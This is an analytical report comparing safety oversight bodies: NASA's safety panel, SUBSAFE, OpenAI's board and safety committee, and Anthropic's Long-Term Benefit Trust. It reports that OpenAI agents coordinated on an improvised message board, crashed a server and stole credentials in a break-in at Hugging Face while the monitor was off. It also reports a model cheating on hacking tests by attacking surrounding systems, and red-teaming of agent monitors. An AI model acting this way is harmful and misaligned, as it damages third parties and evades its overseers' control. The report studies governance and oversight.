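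In March 2002 the panel reported that work on the space shuttle's long-term safety had deteriorated. Its chairman, Richard Blomberg, told Congress the next month that he had never been so worried about the shuttle. On February 1, 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch.

The warning matches the accident less closely than it seems to. The panel was concerned about tight budgets and a growing backlog of improvements, and Blomberg said he was not worried about the present flight, the next, or perhaps the one after that. The panel had also been more reassuring in 1996, when it reviewed a contract that gave a private company much of the responsibility for shuttle safety. It concluded then that the effort to streamline the programme had not created unacceptable risks. The Columbia Accident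 Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) later found that this contract had helped weaken NASA's safety system.

In the year before the accident, NASA removed two consultants and five of the panel's nine members, and a sixth member resigned in protest. Some of them believed the agency wanted to suppress their criticism. NASA replied that it had changed the panel's charter in April 2001, before the 2002 warnings, to make members rotate. It said those who left had served an average of 12 years. One of the new members had been launch director for 52 shuttle flights.

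The new panel had no more influence than the old one. All nine members and two consultants resigned in September 2003, after the accident investigators published their report. *NASA safety panel members resign* (2003) reported that one member wanted to give NASA's head more freedom to restructure the panel, while others were frustrated that the agency had not taken their concerns seriously. Most of the members had been replaced since early 2002, so the panel's weakness probably had more to do with its advisory role than with who sat on it. NASA let the replacement panel assign work to the agency's new engineering and safety centre, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA names new safety advisory panel*.

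NASA's own safety staff were no better placed to stop a flight. The accident investigators found that the staff were funded by the programmes they checked, and that one official had to independently assess his own activities. A 2002 review had proposed giving an independent safety office one of three "keys" to each launch, so that it could block a shuttle flight. The investigators thought this solution imperfect but agreed that such an office needed the authority to halt preparations.

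While Columbia was in orbit, engineers on the Debris Assessment Team studied the foam strike. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board judged that the team was well led and had the right expertise, but that its role was unclear and it had little direct contact with the managers running the mission. Those managers would not authorize pictures of the shuttle because they saw no need for them. Long before the analysis began, they had decided the damage was a maintenance matter.

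More skilled engineers on the team would probably have made no difference. A more curious manager could have ordered the pictures, but the investigators blamed NASA's structure and culture more than individuals, and a new manager would have faced the same pressures. Still, replacing the people with the power to act would have been more likely to matter than replacing their advisers. The pictures might still not have saved the crew, since managers believed they could do nothing about serious damage, although they had never studied the question.

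### Oversight that stopped something

Two months after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963, the US Navy started SUBSAFE, an oversight programme to prevent flooding. SUBSAFE restricted how deep each submarine could go and how it could manoeuvre until an independent check had recertified it. The Navy lost another submarine, *Scorpion*, in 1968, but *Scorpion* had not completed its certification, and nobody has established why it sank.

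SUBSAFE's reviewers have power over exceptions as well as certification. A submarine programme's managers cannot relax a safety requirement unless both the technical authority and the organization that verifies compliance agree. NASA was much more willing to make exceptions. It listed 4,222 shuttle components whose failure could destroy the vehicle and its crew, and had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

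The accident investigators also praised the Aerospace Corporation, a research organization that must verify that certain Air Force rockets are ready for launch. It has its own laboratories and thousands of employees, and it faces no pressure over cost or schedule. Rockets under this process failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial rockets, although part of the difference may come from the rockets themselves.

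Expertise is clearly part of these programmes' strength, but they combine it with authority, their own sources of information and protection from budget pressure. The Navy's nuclear-reactor programme, for example, gives its director a term of at least eight years. The comparison can't separate the effects of these features. The investigators also chose organizations that had largely avoided accidents, so they left out any with a similar structure that failed anyway.

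Hindsight creates the opposite problem for the disasters. After the first 737 MAX crash, US regulators estimated that the existing fleet would have a fatal MCAS crash every two to three years on average if Boeing did not correct the software. The second crash came after 132 days. If crashes occurred at random at the estimated rate, the chance of one that soon was between 11% and 17%. So although Boeing's directors ignored the danger, there was a more than 80% chance of no second crash in that period. Without one, they might have seemed prudent for waiting until the regulators had finished.

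In 2006, the New York Sun reported that NASA had forced out an official days before the shuttle Discovery's planned launch. The official had doubted that the shuttle was safe to fly. Discovery flew that July and returned safely. That doesn't prove the official wrong, because a flight with a 5% chance of disaster would still succeed 19 times in 20.

Successful oversight is hard to recognize. In February 2009, NASA's reviewers declined to clear Discovery for launch because a fuel-system valve had broken on an earlier shuttle flight and engineers needed more time to study the danger. Discovery flew safely in March. The delay of a few weeks may have prevented an accident or been unnecessary, and the safe flight doesn't show which.

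## OpenAI's board and safety committee, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, four groups with different members have overseen safety at OpenAI: the nonprofit board that dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, a safety committee that he sat on, the same committee without him, and the committee since Paul Christiano joined. Altman has run the company for all but five days of that time, so comparing these groups avoids some of the problems of comparing different companies. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of makeup, because the groups also had different powers and reviewed different models.

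### The 2023 board

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members. Chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for the company. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Three other outsiders had left earlier that year, and nobody had replaced them.

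The board had more legal power over its company than most boards. It controlled the business that sold ChatGPT, owed its duty to the nonprofit's mission and not to investors, and could dismiss the chief executive by majority vote. No shareholder could remove the directors, who chose their own successors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no board seat. The outside directors held no shares in the company, although D'Angelo's firm sold a chatbot app that relied partly on OpenAI's models.

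The directors knew much less than this power would suggest. Toner said in a 2024 interview that they learned about the November 2022 launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund. Altman replied that he disagreed very significantly with her recollection. Managers might have thought in good faith that the launch didn't need the board's attention, because ChatGPT ran on a version of GPT-3.5, a family of models that OpenAI was already selling to developers, and the company expected a modest research preview. But if the directors did learn about the launch from Twitter, they could not have delayed it, whatever their backgrounds.

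Tests in India are harder to defend, because they avoided a review by the joint Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to examine powerful models before release. In 2024 Microsoft confirmed to *The New York Times* that it had run small tests there with an early version of GPT-4 before the joint board reviewed them, and said the joint board approved them later. The journalist Keach Hagey reported that OpenAI's outside directors learned of the tests only when an employee stopped one of the directors after a six-hour board meeting, at which neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned them.

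The missed review probably put nobody in danger. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified about the Deployment Safety Board in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She said that the model itself did not present a huge risk, but that the company needed to set strong precedents before the technology became more powerful, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

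Hagey also described a case in which one director's habits made a difference. Altman told the board that the joint safety board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork, as any director could have, and found approval for only one.

### The removal of Altman and its reversal

The outside directors got most of their evidence against Altman from inside the company. In a 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever said he had sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another, with much of the evidence coming from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the board acted. It also reports Murati's testimony that Altman had undermined her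 and did not always tell the truth.

On November 17, 2023, Sutskever and the three formally independent directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the board. The dismissal needed four of six votes, and Altman and Brockman were unlikely to agree, so all four of the other directors had to support it. The independent directors therefore needed the vote of Sutskever, an OpenAI employee, and without him they would also have had much less evidence.

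Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter demanding that the board resign and threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Sutskever signed it too. Many of the employees owned shares they were about to sell in a deal valuing the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned after five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

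Altman's defenders have a serious case. The directors gave him no warning and no chance to answer the accusations. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the firing for the new board and found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development did not prompt the decision. Sutskever himself said in his deposition that the directors had rushed the process because they were inexperienced in board matters. The new board published only a summary of the review, so outsiders can't check how the firm reached its conclusions.

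The 2026 trial did not settle whether OpenAI's directors should have dismissed Altman in 2023, because Musk's claims concerned whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. The jury heard from Campbell, from an expert on nonprofits, and from a director who had voted to dismiss Altman. All three suggested that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission, Piedmont Exedra reported. Musk's lawyers had chosen these witnesses, and Musk runs a competing AI company. Altman testified to rebut the criticism of his leadership, according to Fortune (2026). OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) recounts that when asked whether he always told the truth, he replied that there were surely times in his life when he had not. The jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge accepted its advisory verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live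 updates*.

More experienced directors might have handled the dismissal differently. For example, they might have spoken to Microsoft and senior staff first and learned that it would fail. In Hermalin and Weisbach's model, a chief executive who is hard to replace can bargain for a friendlier board. This fits what followed unusually well, except that the bargaining took days rather than years. The crisis is weaker evidence about deployment decisions, because the 2023 board is not known to have blocked or delayed any release and, according to WilmerHale, was not trying to.

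### A safety committee with and without Altman

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee on May 28, 2024, about two weeks after Sutskever and Jan Leike, who jointly led its research on controlling future AI systems, announced they were leaving. The committee had nine members: Altman, Taylor, D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman (a former general counsel of Sony) and five employees. Six of the nine, including Altman, worked for the company, and Altman was helping to review his own plans. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, where he also had a seat.

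Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, also joined as an outside director that June, as did Zico Kolter in August. On September 16, 2024, after a 90-day review, Altman, Taylor and the employees left the committee. That left four outside directors, D'Angelo, Seligman, Nakasone and Kolter, with Kolter as chair. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests of major models, and the committee, "along with the full board", could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns.

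Removing Altman has been the most important change in the committee's makeup, but the committee also gained its power to delay releases that week. If the committee became stricter afterward, either change could explain why. The only release OpenAI linked to the committee at the time was o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI began selling a preview of o1 on September 12, three days before the board formally gave the committee its new authority.

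The committee's powers became clearer in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the committee the right to:

- oversee and review how OpenAI manages safety and security when it develops and deploys models;
- approve the company's actions on safety and security, through a contract between the nonprofit and the company;
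- require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it;
- send its chair to every meeting of the company's board and that board's committees, and have him receive whatever safety information the directors receive.

Safety committee members may consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety. The same rule applies to the company's directors, although it is hard to check what a director considered.

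Few of these powers were new. Under the memorandum, the committee "has and will continue to have" the authority to halt a release, and Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirmed what his committee could already do (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). But the powers are now harder for OpenAI to take away, a protection the 2023 board lacked. OpenAI must notify California's attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority, a San Francisco court settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

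The power to halt applies to a "release", but some of the most serious risks now arise when a company trains and tests a model. The approval right may cover those activities, but the contract that defines it is not public.

To address the overlap between the committee and the company's board, the memorandum requires annual training for directors who serve on both the nonprofit's board and the company's. The company's own chief compliance officer helps provide the training. OpenAI has not published the committee's voting rule, but if the committee decided by majority in 2025, the three members with seats on both boards could have outvoted Kolter.

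### Two delays and no recorded votes

Opinions of the new arrangement differed at first. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, expected the committee to have a "pretty active role". Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company.

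Kolter could have answered Weissman, but when asked in late 2025 whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, he said that its proceedings were confidential. He disclosed the two formal requests for a delay only in May 2026, when he testified in Musk's lawsuit. Lopatto and Field, who covered the trial, also reported that he testified that the committee had formally delayed models.

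His testimony shows that Weissman's criticism was too strong, at least if the requests came before October 2025. It is much weaker evidence on whether the committee's makeup affected its decisions. OpenAI announced no change to the committee's membership between September 2024 and Christiano's arrival in September 2026, so the same four people probably made both requests. Nobody has disclosed which models they delayed, for how long, or whether all four agreed. No member's vote is public, nor is any case in which the committee refused a release outright.

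### The Hugging Face break-in and Astra

The committee faced a harder test in summer 2026. OpenAI's agents, which are AI models that act on their own over many steps, had been exchanging messages on an improvised internal message board since May 12, according to Not For Private Gain. Staff noticed the messages but did not understand their significance. On June 27, employees traced suspicious activity to a test of the models' hacking ability and advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later.

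About 700 agents then took part in the attack on Hugging Face, stealing credentials and copying private code. OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible. The software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of trouble had not been running on these tests.

Employees had several chances to stop the tests before the attack. A security expert on the committee might have objected to resuming them on July 7. Nakasone has more experience defending networks than almost any other director in the industry, but he could have used it only if someone told him about the crashed server. OpenAI has said the committee would oversee the investigation, but it has not said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings.

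After the break-in, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. In early August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, its next major model, and slowed Astra's development. A model is critical under the company's Preparedness Framework if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. By September 1 OpenAI had concluded that Astra was its first model to meet this threshold.

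*Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to cheat in 56% of cases when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI decided to release Astra but limit its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, including the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure.

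None of the main accounts credits the committee with the pause, the delay or the restricted release. *Path to Astra* describes what "we" did throughout and does not mention the committee. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, the first report of the slowdown, attributes it to the Preparedness Framework. In *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026), a spokesperson said Astra was some weeks late because "everything was paused after Hugging Face" and the company had then taken extra time over safety. OpenAI also deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the attack, again without saying who decided.

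The committee may still have been involved. Its approval right should cover this kind of decision, and a company has little reason to announce that its overseers made it wait. The committee may also have influenced Astra's release two years in advance. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee would approve the framework for judging whether models were ready to launch, and its members could have insisted then on a strict threshold for hacking.

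However, the break-in and the framework are enough to explain the delay, and managers might have slowed down under a different committee or none. The first pause came straight after the break-in, which had embarrassed OpenAI and damaged another company. The framework already required stronger safeguards for a critical model, though Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI had not specified those safeguards, which it was supposed to do before any model reached that level.

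### Paul Christiano's appointment

Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the Safety and Security Committee on September 9, 2026. That was about a month after OpenAI slowed Astra's development and eight days after it announced the restricted release, so his appointment can't have caused either decision.

Christiano has more expertise in AI alignment than most company directors and has published the most explicit opinion about the danger. In a footnote to his statement on joining, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within one year and 15% within three. These estimates imply an average risk of about 6% in each of the second and third years. He cautioned that the figures express a subjective belief and do not come from a precise model.

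Christiano expects AI systems that can fully automate AI research to arrive within several months to several years, and thinks progress could then become very fast. He worries that training agents to maximize reward may lead them to seek power and hide what they do. He wrote that developers should slow down where necessary, but that his joining neither endorsed nor criticized OpenAI's safety practices.

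Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining the boards of both the company and the nonprofit, but the OpenAI Foundation describes him as a non-voting observer on the company's board. He is more independent because he is not a director of the business whose releases he reviews, but he can't vote on its budget or its chief executive. He also advises the US government's centre for testing AI models. He will recuse himself there from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations, so the government loses some of the expertise that OpenAI has gained.

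His vote could matter a lot if the committee decides by majority. Before he joined, three of the four members had to agree to halt a release. Three votes are still a majority of five, so he needs only two colleagues to agree with him. Suppose each of the other four would independently vote to halt a doubtful release with probability 0.2. The chance of a halt would have been about 3% before he joined, and would be about 18% if he voted for one. The increase would be smaller if the members usually reach consensus, or if the other four already shared his concerns. He wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously they took these issues.

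Christiano joined after a serious incident, but with no known change in the committee's powers. Nakasone and Kolter also joined without a known change, while the committee could only advise.

| Date | Change in membership | What else changed at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Toner, McCauley and Sutskever leave the board; Taylor and Summers join | Staff and Microsoft had forced the board to take Altman back |
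| May 2024 | New committee of Altman, three outside directors and five employees | The leaders of OpenAI's research on controlling future AI had left |
| June and August 2024 | Nakasone, then Kolter, joins the committee | Nothing in its powers: it could still only make recommendations |
| September 2024 | Altman, Taylor and the employees leave the committee; Kolter becomes chair | The committee gained the power to delay releases |
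| October 2025 | None | Agreements with two states protected the committee's powers |
| September 2026 | Christiano joins the committee | Hugging Face break-in; first model with critical hacking abilities; deadline for a second director who serves only the nonprofit |

Because of the break-in, comparing OpenAI's releases before and after September 2026 would not isolate Christiano's influence. The committee's records would be better evidence, since they would show whether he asked for tests that nobody had requested before and whether his colleagues changed their minds after hearing from him.

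### What the committee can find out

The committee's members work part-time. About 200 people at OpenAI work on safety, according to Lopatto and Field's report of Kolter's testimony, but they work for the company. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff to help with oversight. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit had no staff dedicated to AI safety research and described it as a "grantmaking organization". The 2025 terms would let the committee get more help, because they require the company to provide the personnel and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs. The nonprofit's board has the final word if they disagree about how much that is.

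The committee has no staff of its own, so it relies heavily on the company's employees being willing to speak openly. That willingness came into question in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Wang had co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. Balesni had tested whether models pursue goals their developers did not intend.

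In their letter to the committee and two other bodies, Korbak and colleagues answered several accusations. They denied leaking information to a news site about new kinds of model whose reasoning would be harder to monitor. They believed their contacts with outside groups had stayed within the scope of their jobs, and said the company was still writing its rules on such contacts during the break-in investigation. Wang had opened a sensitive email to an executive. She said she did so by accident, through access that the IT department had failed to remove, and reported it within minutes. They also mentioned a rumour about a board-level memo being shared, which they said OpenAI had never raised with them.

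The letter gives one side of a dispute and can't establish why OpenAI dismissed the three. A company may have good reason to dismiss people who share confidential material, even if they work on safety. But the effect on other employees doesn't depend entirely on who was right. The three wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and no longer knew where the limits were. Balesni said he had discussed his work with board members directly, so some directors had been hearing from safety staff without going through the chief executive. If employees now avoid such conversations, the committee will know less than it did, even if its members and powers stay the same. The committee has not publicly responded to the letter.

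The letter also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators. Altman had pledged on September 12 to give them "employee-like access". In a recent precedent, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent three weeks in July and August testing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They could read the company's code and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, reported finding a number of new vulnerabilities. Their 61-page internal report went to OpenAI's researchers and security staff.

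On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the organizations that would work inside the company. The published terms vary.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable |
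| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks; OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly reports to OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly how OpenAI's conditions limited its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

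Critics thought the programme fell well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee approaches an Apollo assessor, the assessor must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, unless the company has approved that employee in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such programmes, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026) welcomed the choice of organizations but agreed that the terms did not meet the pledge. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire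 for more than $5 billion, which is a reason to be careful about calling Goodfire independent.

The terms of Transluce's pilot may be more valuable to the safety committee than the choice of assessors. Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to the committee, which will receive its complete findings without redactions. An expert member such as Christiano or Kolter will have evidence that OpenAI's managers did not write, and could ask Transluce about tests that seem to be missing. OpenAI still decides what Transluce can see, and the assessors' six weeks began only in early December. The agreement also prevents Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If one of those models does badly, the committee will know, but the public won't be able to tell whether the committee acted.

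## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Unlike OpenAI's safety committee, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can't halt a release itself. Its trustees, who own no shares in the company, choose most of Anthropic's directors. The trust's makeup could therefore affect a release if trustees elected directors who judge danger differently, or if they persuaded the existing directors and managers to be more careful.

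### How trustees could stop a release

When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it expected the board to keep making the important decisions and did not expect trustees to intervene in everyday ones. It hoped that directors who answered partly to people with no financial stake in the company would give executives a reason to test future models for catastrophic risks, even if a rival reached the market first.

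The 2026 prospectus keeps this division of work. As Popular AI (2026) noted in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, it denies the trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss magazine's version of a Wall Street Journal article, states that the trust can stop company decisions, but its power to elect and remove directors lets it do so only indirectly. Trustees who opposed a release that management wanted would have to:

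1. learn about the release in time;
2. try to persuade the managers or the board to wait;
3. if that failed, remove directors and elect new ones;
4. rely on the new directors to stop the release or replace the chief executive.

Any of these steps could fail. The company must notify the trust of actions that could significantly alter the business, but an ordinary model release may not qualify. Trustees reportedly also receive regular safety briefings, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports, and approve the reviewer. These rights would make them less dependent on what managers choose to tell them. That dependence is the main weakness of an independent board in Adams and Ferreira's model.

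The third and fourth steps could take weeks, while a company can release a finished model in a day. It is also unclear how much control the board itself has over releases. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, said he had seen no explicit requirement that Anthropic's managers defer to the board on releasing a dangerous model. The trust is therefore better suited to changing how the company's leaders behave over several years than to blocking the release of one model.

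### What the stock-market listing changed

Anthropic's first prospectus (October 26, 2026) and its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (November 17, 2026) describe the trust's powers in the same words. The trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" directors who fill a majority of the authorized seats. The filings differ slightly on when voting stock for employees is created, which is on completion of the share sale in the first and just before the sale in the later one.

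Many descriptions of the trust predate these documents and are no longer accurate. The table compares the original plan with the terms after the listing. The original plan comes from *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an article by the trust's designers on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, and the current terms come from Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), a reading of the final prospectus.

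| Question | Older account | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| How many directors does the trust elect? | One of five at first, rising to three of five | Four of seven, a right it has held since February 2026 |
| Who elects the others? | Common stockholders and, for one seat, investors | All stockholders with general voting rights, among whom the founders have a majority |
| Who chooses new trustees? | The trustees, in consultation with Anthropic | The trustees, by majority vote, after giving notice to the board's nominating committee |

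Trustees still serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. Chinese directors who could still be reappointed dissented less than those who could not, but they depended on the people they were supposed to oversee. Anthropic's trustees depend on each other for reappointment, so the yearly vote threatens their independence less.

The founders gained the most from the listing. They previously had no extra voting power, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Their company now holds a single share with 50.1% of the general vote, enough to elect the three directors the trust does not choose. The investors who used to elect one director no longer have a guaranteed seat.

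Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the seven founders also own about 240 million ordinary shares each, together roughly a tenth of the company. Their special share carries no right to profits, and issuing more stock can't dilute it. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use it, its votes follow the split among ordinary shareholders. It disappears after the company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust should gain influence as the founders leave.

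However, the trust may then find directors harder to replace. After the founders' share disappears, the board will divide into three groups that face election in different years, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. If the trust's four seats are spread across all three groups, only one or two will come up for election each year, so trustees who want faster change will have to remove directors mid-term.

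### The seat that decides the majority

The trust has less control over one of its four board seats than over the others. According to a TechCrunch report, summarized in Chinese by 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the trust's choice for this "designated" seat, or the removal of that director if the trust does not allege misconduct. If the committee refuses, the company's employees vote on the matter.

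Suppose the trustees think the designated director is too willing to approve risky releases, but she has done nothing improper. The committee can then refuse to remove her. If the employees side with the committee, the trust can still replace its other three directors, but three of seven is not a majority. The founders also elect three, so the designated director has the deciding vote when the two groups disagree.

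The nominating committee, which can challenge the trust, isn't independent of management. One of its members is Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, who is a founder and the chief executive's sister. Nasdaq's exemption for controlled companies allows this, and Anthropic qualifies because the trust controls most of the board seats.

Employees would have the final say, and nobody knows how they would vote. The founders can't vote as employees, and many employees may have joined Anthropic because they care about safety. But employees might resist trustees who seemed to threaten the company's success, as OpenAI's staff resisted their board in 2023.

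A large enough supermajority of stockholders may also be able to overrule the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post written before the listing, objected that the company had not publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. loops found no such override in the company's pre-listing certificate of incorporation, and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which is not public.

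The size of the supermajority now matters a great deal, as does whether the founders' special share counts towards it. If the threshold were 75% of the general vote and the share did count, the founders would need only about half of the remaining votes, some of which they would already hold through their ordinary shares.

### The trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023, after a year-long search. Since then, the trustees have chosen their own successors.

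| Trustee | Background | Time on the trust |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Global health | Since 2023 |
| Kanika Bahl | Global development | From 2023; gone by October 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Charity management | From 2023; gone by October 2026 |
| Jason Matheny | Security and technology policy; head of the research institute RAND | 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment research | 2023 to April 2024 |
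| Richard Fontaine | National security | Since 2025 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Law and international affairs | From January 2026; gone by October 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economics and central banking | Since summer 2026 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Astrophysics | Since October 2026 |

Of the five original trustees, only Shah remains. The two who knew most about AI risk left first, and neither is known to have left over a disagreement with Anthropic. Matheny stepped down in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Christiano left four months later to lead AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. The expertise that made them useful as trustees also brought them other work that was hard to combine with the role. An economist or a doctor would face this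 problem less often, so a trust with strict rules on conflicts may lose its AI specialists even if nobody wants them to leave.

The later appointments reflect a broader idea of what could go wrong. When Cuéllar joined, Shah said in Anthropic's announcement that AI was becoming a defining factor in competition between countries and that the trust needed people who understood this. Bernanke knows about economic shocks. Stubbs has the strongest scientific training of the current trustees and belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on national security. None of the four is an alignment researcher.

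Frazier called the selection of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." He thought the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could either help preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trust's independence. The founders' influence on the current trustees is harder to trace because three of the four joined under rules that let trustees choose their successors, although the company had a chance to comment.

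### The directors they chose

The trust has elected four directors. Jay Kreps, who ran the software company Confluent, joined the board in May 2024. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, joined in 2025. Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors who served in the first Trump White House, joined in February 2026. Vas Narasimhan of Novartis joined in April 2026.

Outsiders have sometimes listed Daniela Amodei instead of Liddell as one of the trust's directors. Under the certificate of incorporation, if loops read it correctly, the common stockholders fill her seat and the trust fills Liddell's. Anthropic announced on April 14, 2026, that the trust had appointed Narasimhan.

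His arrival gave the trust's directors four of the seven filled seats, their first majority. It lasted just over five weeks, because Kreps left on May 22 and his seat was still empty in late October. That left the trust's directors with three of six votes, too few to win if the chief executive broke a tie against them. Anthropic's prospectus accurately describes a majority of the "authorized" members, but that count includes the empty seat, which has no vote. Filling that seat would have increased the trust's power more than replacing any one of its directors with a better-qualified person.

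Kreps joined a month after Christiano left, so all four directors arrived when the trust had no alignment researcher. This means we can't compare directors chosen by AI specialists with directors chosen by generalists. A trust with Christiano and Matheny might have looked for at least one director who had studied AI risk, or it might have wanted the same experienced executives for a fast-growing company.

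### Evidence of influence on decisions

The appointments are the trust's best-documented effect. They also determined who sits on the board's safety and risk committee, which consists of Liddell and Narasimhan. Neither trained in AI safety, though Narasimhan has experience with medicines. Anthropic has published no votes by the committee or the board, so outsiders can't tell whether these two directors have changed a release.

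The Financial Times reported that trustees encouraged Anthropic to release Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, to a limited group. This is the most direct evidence that trustees have tried to influence a deployment decision, but it is weaker than Anthropic's own announcements of appointments because it is a newspaper's account of the trust's private advice.

Even if the report is right, the trustees' encouragement may have made little difference. Anthropic may already have planned to limit Mythos, and it had good reasons to. A model that finds security flaws is dangerous if attackers get it before defenders have repaired their systems, and a serious attack could have damaged the company. OpenAI later restricted Astra's hacking abilities in much the same way, although its safety committee has different powers and members. Two such different bodies are unlikely to have reached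 similar policies by coincidence, so the danger probably explains much of the caution at both companies.

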